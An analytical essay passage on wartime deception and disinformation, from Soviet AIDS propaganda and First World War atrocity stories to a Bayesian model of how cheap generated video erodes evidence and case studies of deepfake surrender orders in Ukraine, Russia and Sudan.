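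The campaign gained a scientific advocate in Jakob Segal, an East German biologist who wrote a study with his wife Lilli arguing that AIDS was man-made. A brochure containing the study circulated at the 1986 summit of non-aligned countries in Harare. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, supported the campaign under the name Operation Denver and apparently helped copy and distribute the brochure. Segal always maintained that he had started the research on his own initiative. If he believed his theory, he was spreading someone else's deception in good faith. The surviving files do not settle the matter, because about 90 percent of the Stasi's foreign intelligence records disappeared or were destroyed in 1989 and 1990.

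By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries. That year the KGB told the Bulgarians that their joint effort had spread it widely and that Segal's publications had attracted considerable attention in Africa. This is evidence of coverage, which is easier to measure than how many people believed the story. It is also difficult to name a government decision that the campaign changed.

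The more serious effect may have been on people's health. Selvage and Nehring cite Nicoli Nattrass, a South African researcher who found a growing body of evidence linking AIDS conspiracy beliefs with risky sex, avoiding HIV tests and failing to keep up treatment. These are associations, and people who already distrusted doctors may have been more willing to accept the theories. Other rumours blaming the American government were circulating by 1983. Selvage and Nehring still hold the KGB and the Stasi partly responsible, because the two agencies' campaign popularised the version that named Fort Detrick. They treat any mention of Fort Detrick in an AIDS theory as a rough sign of at least indirect KGB influence.

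The story kept circulating after the deceivers admitted their part in it. A former East German intelligence officer went on German television in 1990 and described his department's role, and Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, confirmed the KGB's part in 1992. In February 2018 the French service of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, was still citing Segal's thesis about Fort Detrick. By then, people who had never heard of *Patriot* could pick up the theory from one another, without help from an intelligence service.

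### British atrocity stories and their aftermath

Some atrocity stories of the First World War started from real crimes. German troops killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in the first months of the war. In May 1915 a British committee under Lord Bryce published accounts of mass shootings, many of them well founded, alongside stories of mutilated women and children that later investigators could not confirm. The committee members had not interviewed the witnesses themselves. Soldiers and newspapers also spread a story that Germans had crucified a Canadian sergeant near Ypres. Canada could not supply proof when Germany formally complained in 1919.

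The most notorious story appeared in April 1917, when *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* reported that Germany was boiling down its own dead soldiers for fat. A German newspaper had described a plant for processing *Kadaver*, a word that normally means animal carcasses, and British papers translated it as corpses. Germany denied the story, but the atrocities it had actually committed made the story easier to believe. Lord Robert Cecil, a British minister, told Parliament that he could not confirm it but that, given Germany's other actions, he found nothing incredible in it.

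Historians differ over where the corpse story came from. In 1925 newspapers reported that John Charteris, Britain's former chief of military intelligence in France, had told a dinner audience in New York that he invented the story by switching the captions on two photographs. Charteris denied saying so. Later historians have mostly traced the story to rumours at the front and careless or willing newspapers, with official propagandists taking it up afterwards, so it may have begun partly as an honest error. In December 1925 the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that he accepted Germany's denial.

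Writers and historians also disagree about how much the stories achieved during the war. Many American writers of the 1920s and 1930s thought British propaganda had drawn the United States into the war. Later historians have generally given more weight to German submarine attacks on American ships.

Exposing the false atrocity stories of the First World War had a large effect, but it also discredited true reports. In 1928 the British politician Arthur Ponsonby collected many of the false stories in *Falsehood in War-Time*, and readers in Britain and America learned to treat atrocity reports as a standard trick of governments. Many came to doubt that the German army had killed civilians in Belgium, although it had.

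This suspicion remained when news of the Nazi extermination of the Jews arrived. In December 1942 the *Christian Century*, an American Protestant magazine, compared a report that the Nazis were processing Jewish corpses with the old corpse-factory lie. The report was largely a rumour, but the magazine used it to question a wider account of mass murder that was true. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that reports of gas chambers reminded him of the corpse-factory story. Within days, Britain and the United States removed a reference to gas chambers from a joint declaration on German crimes in Poland, citing insufficient evidence.

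Cavendish-Bentinck's note is unusually direct evidence that an old falsehood influenced how an official judged a true report, but it doesn't show that the falsehood was the main reason for disbelief. The scale of the murders had no precedent, Germany controlled access to the sites, and some officials distrusted Jewish and Polish witnesses. Disbelief also wasn't universal. In December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned Germany's extermination of the Jews. When Gallup asked Americans the next month about reports that two million Jews had been killed, 47 percent thought they were true and 29 percent thought they were a rumour. Historians disagree about how many doubters were thinking of the First World War, and about whether firmer belief would have led the Allies to do more.

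### A genuine telegram

The public could mistake real evidence for a fake even before the exposures of the 1920s. In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, sent a coded telegram to his envoy in Mexico, instructing him to offer Mexico an alliance and help in recovering Texas, Arizona and New Mexico if the United States entered the war. British codebreakers intercepted the telegram.

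Publishing the Zimmermann telegram would help Britain only if Americans believed it was real, and the British could not openly explain how they had got it. They were reading German codes and had been intercepting messages on a cable that American diplomats used. They therefore obtained a second copy in Mexico City so they could suggest that someone had stolen the telegram there. They gave the text to the American government in late February 1917, and American newspapers printed it on 1 March.

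Pro-German editors, opponents of the war and some senators suspected that the Zimmermann telegram was a British forgery. The suspicion was reasonable, since Britain badly wanted the United States in the war and had supplied the text. American officials found the coded message in a telegraph company's files, and an American diplomat in London decoded it with British help. Most of the public could not repeat that check and had to take their government's word. On 3 March, Zimmermann admitted to journalists that the telegram was real, and the claim of forgery collapsed.

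The historian Barbara Tuchman, in her 1958 book on the Zimmermann telegram, thought it ended President Woodrow Wilson's hesitation about going to war. Thomas Boghardt's later history gives it a much smaller part in changing American opinion. Wilson had already broken off relations with Germany over submarine warfare, and German submarines sank three American ships in mid-March, after the telegram was public. Wilson cited the telegram when he asked Congress for war on 2 April, but the sinkings alone might have led him to ask.

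Zimmermann could have tried to deny the telegram, as governments now do with real footage of their forces' actions. The coded copy would have shown that Germany had sent Mexico a message, but to know what it said, Americans would still have had to trust a decoding that depended on Britain.

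## What history and a simple model predict about cheap video

Americans who read the Zimmermann telegram in March 1917 had to weigh how likely Germany was to make such an offer against how likely Britain was to forge one. Viewers of war footage now face the same problem many times a day. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, lets them weigh the two possibilities with numbers.

### Bayes' rule and a video clip

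In its simplest form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how likely the viewer thought an event was before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which measure how likely the viewer should consider the event after seeing the evidence.

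Suppose 10 percent of online rumours that a missile has hit an airbase are true, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Convincing footage appears after 80 percent of real strikes, and a convincing fake appears for 1 percent of false rumours. The likelihood ratio is 80, so the posterior odds are 80 to 9, and a viewer who sees convincing footage should be about 90 percent sure the strike happened.

If video generators become so cheap that a convincing fake follows 40 percent of the false rumours, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the posterior odds to 2 to 9. The same real footage should then leave the viewer only about 18 percent sure that the rumour is true, because similar footage now turns up far more often when nothing has happened.

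Out of 1,000 rumours, 100 are true and lead to 80 real clips. The 900 false ones lead to 9 fake clips in the first case and 360 in the second. So 80 of the 89 clips a viewer might come across are real in the first case, compared with 80 of 440 in the second.

The viewer's starting belief also matters much more when fakes are common:

| Belief before the clip | Belief after it, if fakes follow 1% of false rumours | Belief after it, if fakes follow 40% |
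|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 67% |
| 80% | over 99% | 89% |

When fakes are rare, a clip can make people take seriously something they had thought very unlikely, but when fakes are common, it mostly persuades people who already half believed the story.

A second, independent source can restore much of the lost certainty. Suppose a satellite image shows damage 90 percent of the time after a real strike and 2 percent of the time otherwise. A viewer who was 18 percent sure after the clip that the strike happened would be 91 percent sure after seeing damage in the image. If the image showed no damage, a viewer who was 90 percent sure after the clip should drop to about 48 percent. Ten accounts reposting one clip add almost no evidence, because they all depend on the same file.

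*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a similar model and notes that the model wrongly treats the rate of fakes as fixed. Campaigns choose how many fakes to make and platforms choose what to amplify, so the rate will vary from one event to another. Forgers have much more reason to fake the sinking of an aircraft carrier than damage to a minor road. Viewers should therefore be most suspicious of the most dramatic footage, which unfortunately includes real footage of the events that matter most.

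### Two ways to be wrong

A viewer who still thinks fakes are rare will be 90 percent sure that each of the 440 clips is genuine, and will be wrong about 360 of them. A viewer who has adjusted will be 18 percent sure of each clip, which is correct on average, but will also doubt the 80 genuine ones. Without other evidence, a viewer can avoid one of these errors only by making the other. The philosopher Keith Harris draws this distinction in *Real Fakes*, between how fakes can promote false beliefs and how they can suppress true ones.

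*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* measures the liar's dividend, the benefit of being able to deny genuine footage, as one minus the posterior probability. In this example, the dividend rises from about 10 percent to 82 percent. A denial can also be useful without being believed. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who is shown on video giving an unlawful order and claims that someone cloned the audio. Even if the judges reject the claim, it can delay the case and force an expensive dispute between experts.

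Looking harder at the footage doesn't help much. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production. The viewers could replay each clip as often as they liked. They accepted 64 percent of the real clips as real, but also 57 percent of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from text. A viewer's judgment that a clip was real therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 against these fakes. Viewers did better with animated still photographs, accepting only 21 percent as real footage.

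Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues labelled slightly under half of all clips as AI-generated when exactly half were, so the averages don't support the paper's general conclusion that viewers were biased towards assuming clips were synthetic. The bias did appear with natural scenery, where viewers took about half of the real clips for AI. None of the categories was war footage, and the designers had picked their best generated clips, so the percentages may not apply to a blurred clip of an explosion at night.

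Someone who is only 18 percent sure may still have good reason to act. If sheltering from a false alarm takes a family an hour and ignoring a real missile could kill them, 18 percent is more than enough. Acting at that level of belief makes sense when missing a real event would do more than about four and a half times as much harm as responding to a false one. Responding to a false alarm does much more harm when the response is to move an armoured division, so the same weak evidence can be enough for civilians to take shelter but not for a general to move the division.

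### Why cheap signals persuade less

In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Jack Snyder (2000) explains in *Robert Jervis* that an actor can send signals of its intentions cheaply, whereas indices are evidence of its likely behaviour that is too costly, or too much a part of the actor, to fake. A promise not to attack is a signal, while an army's lack of the fuel to attack is closer to an index.

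For most of its history, film of an event was nearer to an index. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes weaken video as a source of knowledge because videos now carry less information about the events they depict. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) says more plainly that people trust recordings partly because faking them used to take so much time and money. The fall in the likelihood ratio from 80 to 2 is one way to measure this loss.

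In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga think Fallis exaggerates the danger. They compare photographs and videos with animal signals, which remain useful despite much cheating. Funnel-web spiders, for example, compete for webs by shaking them, and the vibrations reveal each spider's weight. A light spider can't easily fake being heavy, though a researcher made one seem heavier by attaching a weight to it. Other signals stay honest because the animals share an interest, because a false signal would burden the sender more than a true one, or because cheats are punished. Cheats also need the signal to stay believable, since they gain nothing by copying one that everyone ignores.

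This reply is more convincing for ordinary photography than for war. Enemies have few interests in common, and they can't punish a cheat without knowing who it is. Some deceivers also gain when people stop trusting any video, because they want only to confuse the target or to discredit genuine footage of a massacre.

Their argument still applies to sources with a reputation to lose. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we consider the social norms around recordings, and that people have faced manipulated photographs before. In the model's terms, each source has its own likelihood ratio, so a news agency that knows its photographer and would suffer from publishing a fake can remain believable even as anonymous clips lose their value as evidence.

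*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) contrasts games in which lies are free and undetectable with the economist Navin Kartik's model, in which the amount of deception depends on the cost of lying. The paper then adds a detector that sometimes exposes the lie. As video becomes cheaper to generate, fakes should therefore become more common unless exposure becomes more likely or more damaging. An anonymous account loses very little when it is exposed, but a defence ministry caught posting a fake under its own name may find it harder to get its true statements believed.

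Indices can deceive too, if the deceiver is willing to use real forces. Egypt moved real troops to the Suez Canal in 1973, and the United States flew real bombers west over the Pacific in 2025. Such deceptions are persuasive because few actors could afford them just to mislead someone. Cheap video may make these deceptions more valuable, since a commander who no longer trusts footage will rely more on radar tracks and troop movements.

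### When to use a deception

The CIA-sponsored deception maxims advise saving a trusted channel for an important occasion. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models when it is better to wait before using resources such as double agents, broken codes and new weapons. These can surprise an opponent, but using them that way usually risks revealing them.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to hacking tools. They define a resource's persistence, P, as the chance that it will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone, and its stealth, S, as the chance that it will still work if the owner uses it now. The best policy is to use it only when the stakes reach some threshold. The value of the resource, V, is then:

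V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Here p is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, G is the average gain when they do, and w discounts the future. A higher threshold raises the gain from each use but makes uses rarer.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes each year. They discount each year by a tenth and give the resource an 80 percent chance of surviving a year unused. If using it cuts that chance to 10 percent, the owner should wait for a roll of three or more. If using it doesn't reduce the chance, the owner should use it every year. The stakes in international crises are more uneven than the rolls of a die, because a few crises matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then by the same formula the owner of the resource with a 10 percent chance of surviving use should wait for stakes of 16 or 32.

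Generated video is like the resource that survives being used. Posting a clip leaves the generator intact, and another clip costs less than a dollar, so the generator's owner has no reason to wait for an important occasion. The owner also has a reason to act quickly when many others have similar tools. Axelrod and Iliev argue that a growing market in undiscovered software flaws makes each flaw less likely to last, because someone else may find it first, so its owner should use it sooner. Similarly, a new way of imitating a general's voice loses value once other people's fakes have put listeners on guard.

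But credible channels are still scarce. A hacked television station, a stolen military radio key or a senior officer's compromised account may work only once, so the old argument for patience still applies. Deceivers should therefore post fakes constantly on public feeds, even when little is at stake, and save the few trusted channels they control for decisions that matter. A generator makes such a channel more useful because whoever controls the channel can quickly produce a face or voice to suit the moment.

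Public trust in footage is also limited, and nobody owns it. Each forger uses up a little of it, and one who held back would only leave more for others to exploit. So although forgers as a group may need people to trust video, as Atencia-Linares and Artiga point out, each has little reason to protect that trust.

The formula is not a planning tool. A commentator on a University of Kent blog objected that its users must guess probabilities and put numbers on effects they cannot measure. But comparing a cheap clip with a scarce channel needs only rough estimates, because using the channel probably destroys it and using the clip doesn't.

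### Five predictions

Fakes alone will rarely mislead commanders who have their own drones, radar and radio intercepts, because those commanders can check a clip against sources the forger does not control, as in the satellite example. Britain had to control nearly every German source in England to sustain Operation Fortitude. A confirmed case of a commander moving major forces because of a generated clip, despite contrary evidence from working sensors, would count against this prediction. Isolated units, militias and civilians are more exposed because they have less to check a clip against.

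The most successful fakes will match what the target already hopes or fears. When clips are weak evidence, the target's conclusion depends mostly on prior belief, which is the mathematical basis of Magruder's principle. Fear adds to the effect because ignoring a real threat can do so much harm. Bayes' rule doesn't account for hope, but the historical cases suggest that people seldom check good news carefully. The prediction would be wrong if fakes that contradicted their audience's expectations persuaded people just as often. A fake that confirms the target's beliefs may also change little, since the target might have acted the same way without it.

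As fakes multiply, people will find real footage easier to dismiss. If this is right, viewers will accept authentic clips less often, or find denials more convincing, when fakes of the same kind of event are common. Partisans rejected inconvenient evidence long before AI, so one official dismissing a video as a deepfake is weak evidence of this effect. Researchers need to compare how viewers respond to similar real footage before and after fakes become common, or compare viewers who have seen many fakes with viewers who have seen few.

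A fake should have its greatest effect before independent evidence arrives and when it accompanies a real physical action. Once missiles have struck a city, viewers have good reason to expect footage of explosions, so they will more readily believe a generated clip of one. The fake explosion at Evin Prison was more believable because Israel had in fact struck the prison. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that a fabricated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated as breaking news in 2023, without a real attack behind it. The prediction would fail if fakes like that one usually influenced decisions as much as those that accompany real strikes, or if most fakes gained influence after satellite images contradicted them. It covers only decisions made under time pressure, and attitudes can behave differently, as the persistence of the Soviet story about AIDS shows.

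Finally, investigators will usually identify who made a fake only after it has had its effect. Alfred Naujocks described the Gleiwitz raid in 1945, six years after the invasion of Poland, and the public learned who Nayirah's father was ten months after the Gulf War ended. Analysts can often show that a clip is false from the clip itself, but identifying its maker may take account records, intercepted messages or a confession. This prediction would be wrong if investigators regularly named the people responsible before the target acted. Intelligence services may sometimes know who was responsible long before anyone is publicly accused, and stay silent to protect their sources.

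### What the historical record leaves out

The most successful deceptions may be missing from history. If Britain had kept its files closed and destroyed the decrypted messages, historians might still describe Garbo, who received an Iron Cross, as a valuable German spy. Failed deceptions go missing too, because a target that never noticed a false signal had nothing to write down. Nobody knows whether more successes or failures are missing, so the surviving record could make deception look either weaker or stronger than it is.

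This matters most for the prediction about commanders. Suppose five generated videos or voice messages had misled military commanders since 2022, and each had a one-in-five chance of becoming public by now. There would be about a one-in-three chance that none had come to light. A lack of known cases is therefore only modest evidence that such deceptions are rare. Fact-checkers' collections consist of fakes that somebody noticed, so they probably contain too many clumsy or widely shared clips and too few sent privately to one officer.

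The older cases also come from a few wars, with the Second World War heavily over-represented, and none involved thousands of strangers producing convincing footage within minutes. It is safer to extrapolate from Fortitude to a general staff with several sources of intelligence than to a public that follows a war on social media. Predictions written in 2026 come after many of the events that might test them, so fitting the India–Pakistan crisis of 2025 is weaker evidence for them than fitting the next war would be.

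Past restraint can also mislead. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be too confident that they can predict their opponents just when the stakes are highest, and that better observation technology could increase the potential for deception. One possible reason is that people who have long had a clear view of the enemy stop questioning what they see. Axelrod and Iliev later cautioned defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low. A state that has secretly gained access to an enemy's command network has good reason not to use it during a border skirmish, and the absence of fakes will then look like evidence that they don't reach commanders.

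## Fake orders and fake calls to surrender

The simplest way to use a deepfake against an army is to show its leader ordering it to stop fighting. The forger has to imitate the leader convincingly, get the clip into a channel the soldiers trust, and get them to act before the real leader can deny it. Forgers have become good at the imitation and have occasionally broken into a trusted channel, but no independent source has documented a soldier obeying a faked order.

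A forger using reenactment can animate the leader's face from a performer's video, a soundtrack or a script. *Face Deepfakes* (Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues, 2025) describes video as the most powerful option, because it supplies expressions and head movements that a soundtrack or script does not.

### Zelensky's surrender

On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a Ukrainian government communications centre warned on Facebook that people might soon see a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. The centre said the video's makers would want to spread panic and "incite our troops to retreat", according to IFLScience.

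On 16 March, hackers broke into Ukraine 24, a national television channel. Its news ticker ran messages in Zelensky's name that claimed he had fled Kyiv and urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons. A fake video about a minute long, in which a strangely motionless Zelensky asked his soldiers to do the same, spread on social media. It also appeared briefly on the channel's website, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab noted in its *Russian War Report* (2022) that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared a copy whose metadata dated it to two hours before the upload.

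Zelensky posted a video denying the surrender within minutes of Ukraine 24's announcement that it had been hacked, according to WIRED's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). The fake may have circulated for longer than that, since the hack came before the announcement. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed copies, while accounts on the Russian network VKontakte spread them. Some Russian commenters suggested that Zelensky had posted the surrender himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

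Ukrainians mostly ridiculed the video, because the head did not match the body and the accent was wrong. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels also began calling it a fake but boasted that it had still persuaded some Ukrainian troops to surrender, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). The channels had an obvious motive to invent those surrenders, and no independent evidence of them has emerged.

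John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Canadian group Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the deepfake was unconvincing and that Zelensky "could reply fast". Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, thought a more professional video could have caused a lot of confusion if it had come out early in a more successful Russian advance on Kyiv. This is plausible because Ukrainians would have had more reason to expect a surrender, and Zelensky might have had more trouble appearing in public.

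A few days later, a deepfake of President Vladimir Putin announcing surrender circulated. Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender* found that someone had made it by altering Putin's mouth in a real Kremlin video from 21 February. Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian who shared it on Twitter, soon admitted that it was fake and told the Russians to learn from its quality, so he seems to have wanted to taunt them more than deceive them.

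### Putin's martial law

The forgers who imitated Putin in June 2023 had a much better channel. From 12:41 to 1:18 p.m. on 5 June, hackers replaced the news programmes of the Moscow-based broadcaster Mir, according to TASS's *Hack into Mir TV, Mir Radio illegal, broadcasting restored*. People in the Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions, which border Ukraine, heard what sounded like Putin announcing that Ukrainian troops had invaded. The voice declared martial law, said an evacuation was under way and promised a decree on general mobilisation.

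The story matched what many listeners already feared. Russians were expecting a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and anti-Kremlin armed groups had been fighting inside Belgorod since late May. DW reported that some residents near the border had already left because of shelling.

The Kremlin said the same day that the address was fake, but officials gave conflicting accounts of how it got on air. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed a hack, while the Rostov authorities told TASS that nobody had hacked a local radio station. It is also unclear whether the forgers used AI. The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) described the voice as probably artificial. Doak (2023), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, judged the fake reasonably well made but found too little evidence to call it a deepfake or to say who made it.

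Doak's colleague Kyle Walter saw no sign of mass confusion on the larger Russian Telegram channels, though he could not rule out local panic. The message was frightening and came through a trusted channel, but it had little visible effect, perhaps partly because it gave listeners little to do immediately. Someone who expects a call-up or an evacuation can wait an hour for details, and by then the Kremlin had denied the announcement. Philip Ingram, a former British military intelligence officer, still considered the operation a success because Russians might start to doubt other broadcasts, but nobody has measured whether they did.

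### Zaluzhny's coup

Valery Zaluzhny, then the commander of Ukraine's armed forces, was popular enough that a call from him to mutiny might have worried the government. On 7 November 2023 at 8:33 p.m., according to Kyiv Post, a Telegram channel called Radio Trukha posted a deepfake of him blaming Zelensky for the failed counteroffensive. The deepfake also showed him accusing Zelensky of killing Zaluzhny's assistant and urging soldiers to disobey their commanders, take their weapons and enter Kyiv.

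The forgers timed the video well. Zaluzhny's assistant had died the day before, when a grenade among his birthday presents exploded. Zaluzhny had also just described the war as a stalemate, which Zelensky publicly disputed. The fact-checking organisation StopFake considered the video high quality.

Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation exposed the Zaluzhnyi deepfake on 8 November, so the denial took longer than Zelensky's had in 2022. The armed forces said the country's leadership was united and, as RBC-Ukraine reported, told people to check whether an official source had published any such video. The clip came from a channel that often posted fakes, according to Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi’s Ouster*. No unit is known to have acted on the video.

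Forgers tried the idea again in February 2024, when the press was reporting that Zelensky wanted to dismiss Zaluzhny. RBC-Ukraine reported that they took a real address by Zaluzhny from the previous December, altered its colours, blurred the background and made him appear to call for a march on Kyiv. Zelensky replaced Zaluzhny that month, and no coup followed.

Another fake appeared to show Zelensky announcing a retreat from Avdiivka, a town Russia was attacking in the autumn of 2023. Ukrinform's *Fake video* found that the forgers had kept the footage from his 31 October address and replaced the audio. They added the logos of a Ukrainian television channel and the national wartime news broadcast, which made the clip look official without requiring a hack. Ukrainian troops withdrew from Avdiivka the following February on their commander's orders.

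### Sudan's former president

In Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary force have been at war since April 2023, an anonymous TikTok account imitated Omar al-Bashir, the president whom the army had overthrown in 2019. From late August 2023 it posted dozens of supposedly leaked recordings in which he seemed to criticise the army's leader. They received hundreds of thousands of views. Bashir was in no position to reply, as he had not appeared in public for a year and was reportedly very ill.

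BBC journalists exposed the recordings in early October. They found that the words and pauses matched earlier online broadcasts by a Sudanese political commentator, which suggests that someone had run the commentator's speech through voice-cloning software. TikTok then removed the account. The recordings had circulated for more than a month, far longer than the Ukrainian fakes had before they were exposed. But they contained no order a soldier could follow, and the journalists could not establish who had made them or why.

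### Lawmakers who seem to want peace

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian members of parliament calling for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The count doesn't show how many viewers were Ukrainian, or how many were soldiers.

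A member of parliament can't order troops to surrender, so these clips are closer to propaganda than to fake orders. They are also easier to believe, because viewers may have heard real members make similar arguments. In *The only way to survive…*, the Ukrainian media outlet Texty.org.ua (2026) cites two examples from that October. One member urged Ukraine to accept President Trump's demands, and another called continuing the war "a path to destruction". Forgers had earlier tried the same approach with Rostyslav Shurma, a former presidential official, but Detector Media noticed that his lips didn't match his voice and that his Ukrainian included Russian phrases.

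Other propagandists have stopped imitating real people. Euromaidan Press describes a video, posted on Facebook in May 2026, in which an AI-generated soldier asks whether his sacrifice is necessary. Because the soldier doesn't exist, nobody can come forward to deny having said this. The video drew over 915,000 views, about seven times as many as the lawmakers did.

| Fake | Channel | Known reach | Denial | Reported behaviour |
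|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky surrenders, 2022 | Hacked television channel, social media | No reliable count | Minutes after the channel announced the hack | Ridicule; unsupported Russian claims of surrenders |
| Putin declares martial law, 2023 | Hacked television and radio | Three regions, audience unknown | Same day | No sign of mass panic |
| Zaluzhny calls for a coup, 2023 | Telegram | No reliable count | Next day | No known mutiny |
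| Bashir's "leaked recordings", 2023 | TikTok | Hundreds of thousands of views | None from Bashir; exposed after more than a month | None reported |
| Lawmakers call for surrender, 2026 | Telegram | About 130,000 views in two weeks | Timing not reported | None reported |

### Why soldiers didn't obey

Soldiers normally get their orders from their commanders, not from television or Telegram. An order to surrender would pass from the general staff down through brigade and battalion commanders, each of whom knows the officer above and can ask for confirmation. Military radio networks add encryption and authentication. In one common procedure, an operator who doubts a caller reads out letters from a secret table and the caller must give the reply it assigns, so an impostor with a cloned voice would also need the table.

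A soldier who sees a surrender video also has good reason to wait. Unlike sheltering from a false missile alarm, obeying a false surrender order could mean captivity or death, while waiting an hour to obey a real one usually does much less harm. The soldier's own officers are also still telling everyone to fight.

The people forgers most want to imitate are also the best placed to rebut a fake. Zelensky could reach millions of people from his phone, and journalists around the world reported his denial. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that works on deepfakes, told WIRED that few other targets would be in such a good position.

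### When a fake order might work

In 2021 Myanmar's military government released a video in which a detained former minister appeared to say that he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader it had overthrown. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many people thought the video was a deepfake. Technical analysis could not settle whether it was, and the former minister could not speak freely about it because he was in military custody.

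A dead leader can't deny a fake either. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that armed groups could use AI to make it seem that a leader had survived an attack. The Taliban did something similar without AI when they hid the death of their founder, Mullah Omar, for two years and kept issuing statements in his name. Video would make such a pretence more convincing, but the pretence works best if the leader's closest subordinates cooperate, as Omar's did. An enemy trying to give orders in a dead general's name would have to fool those subordinates.

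An ill leader may have trouble proving that a real video is real. Fecteau cites Gabon, where many people thought President Ali Bongo's New Year address after a stroke was a deepfake, and officers attempted a coup a week later. He blames the coup attempt on the belief that the video was fake. The officers' statement complained that the speech had deepened doubts about Bongo's fitness to govern, but a genuine video of a sick man could also do that.

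Cutting a unit's communications would block the fake as well as any denial. The attacker would have to jam the real network and then reach the unit by another route, such as a captured radio, a hacked phone or a copy of a trusted website. Russian intelligence may already be preparing such routes against civilians, according to a warning that Euronews' *Ukraine warns of fake government and media sites tied to Russian intelligence* (2026) reported in October.

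The most promising target is probably a junior officer who gets a live call. During an air raid on Kassel in October 1943, German speakers in England posed as German ground controllers over the radio and gave night-fighter pilots false instructions. The pilots had only moments to decide whom to believe. When the Germans switched to women controllers, the British had German-speaking women ready to imitate them. The method caused confusion, but the RAF still lost 43 bombers that night.

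Voice cloning would let an attacker imitate a specific colonel, and live video fakes are now possible too. In September 2024 someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister, held a video call with Ben Cardin, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The caller looked and sounded like Kuleba, and Cardin became suspicious only when the questions turned strange. A lieutenant under fire, using a commercial messaging app because the radio has failed, would have less time to notice. The lieutenant could still hang up and call the colonel back on a known number, which would expose the fake if the real colonel answered. No such call to an officer is publicly known, but an army deceived by one would have little reason to disclose it.

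### Whether democracies should use deepfakes

In March 2023 The Intercept reported that US Special Operations Command was looking for deepfake technology to deceive and influence foreign audiences. The article implied that this was hypocritical, because the US government had spent years warning that deepfakes could destabilise democracies.

John Tramazzo, a US Army lawyer, disagreed in an article for the Modern War Institute. He argued that the armed forces should develop deepfakes to use against enemy forces in war, where they could protect soldiers' lives. He opposed using them short of war because he thought the loss of American credibility would outweigh any benefit. In one of his examples, a commander agrees to appear in several deepfakes so that the enemy thinks he is in several places at once. In another, a fake of a militant leader confuses fighters or discourages recruits.

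The deepfaked commander would serve much the same purpose as General Patton did in Operation Fortitude, and only enemy intelligence would need to see him. But a fake of a militant leader would have to circulate online, where allies, journalists and Americans would see it too. Allowing deepfakes only in wartime wouldn't stop such a clip from reaching people outside the war. Tramazzo acknowledges that American deepfakes could add to "information chaos", and the formal process proposed by Brookings would have to account for that risk.

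A democracy known for making deepfakes would also find it harder to expose an enemy's. Zelensky's denial worked because people believed him and the Ukrainian government. Public fakes of leaders have achieved so little in Ukraine that they don't seem worth risking that credibility. A false voice order on an enemy radio network could achieve more militarily and damage public trust less, because few outsiders would hear it.

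### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war allows a great deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. But it prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

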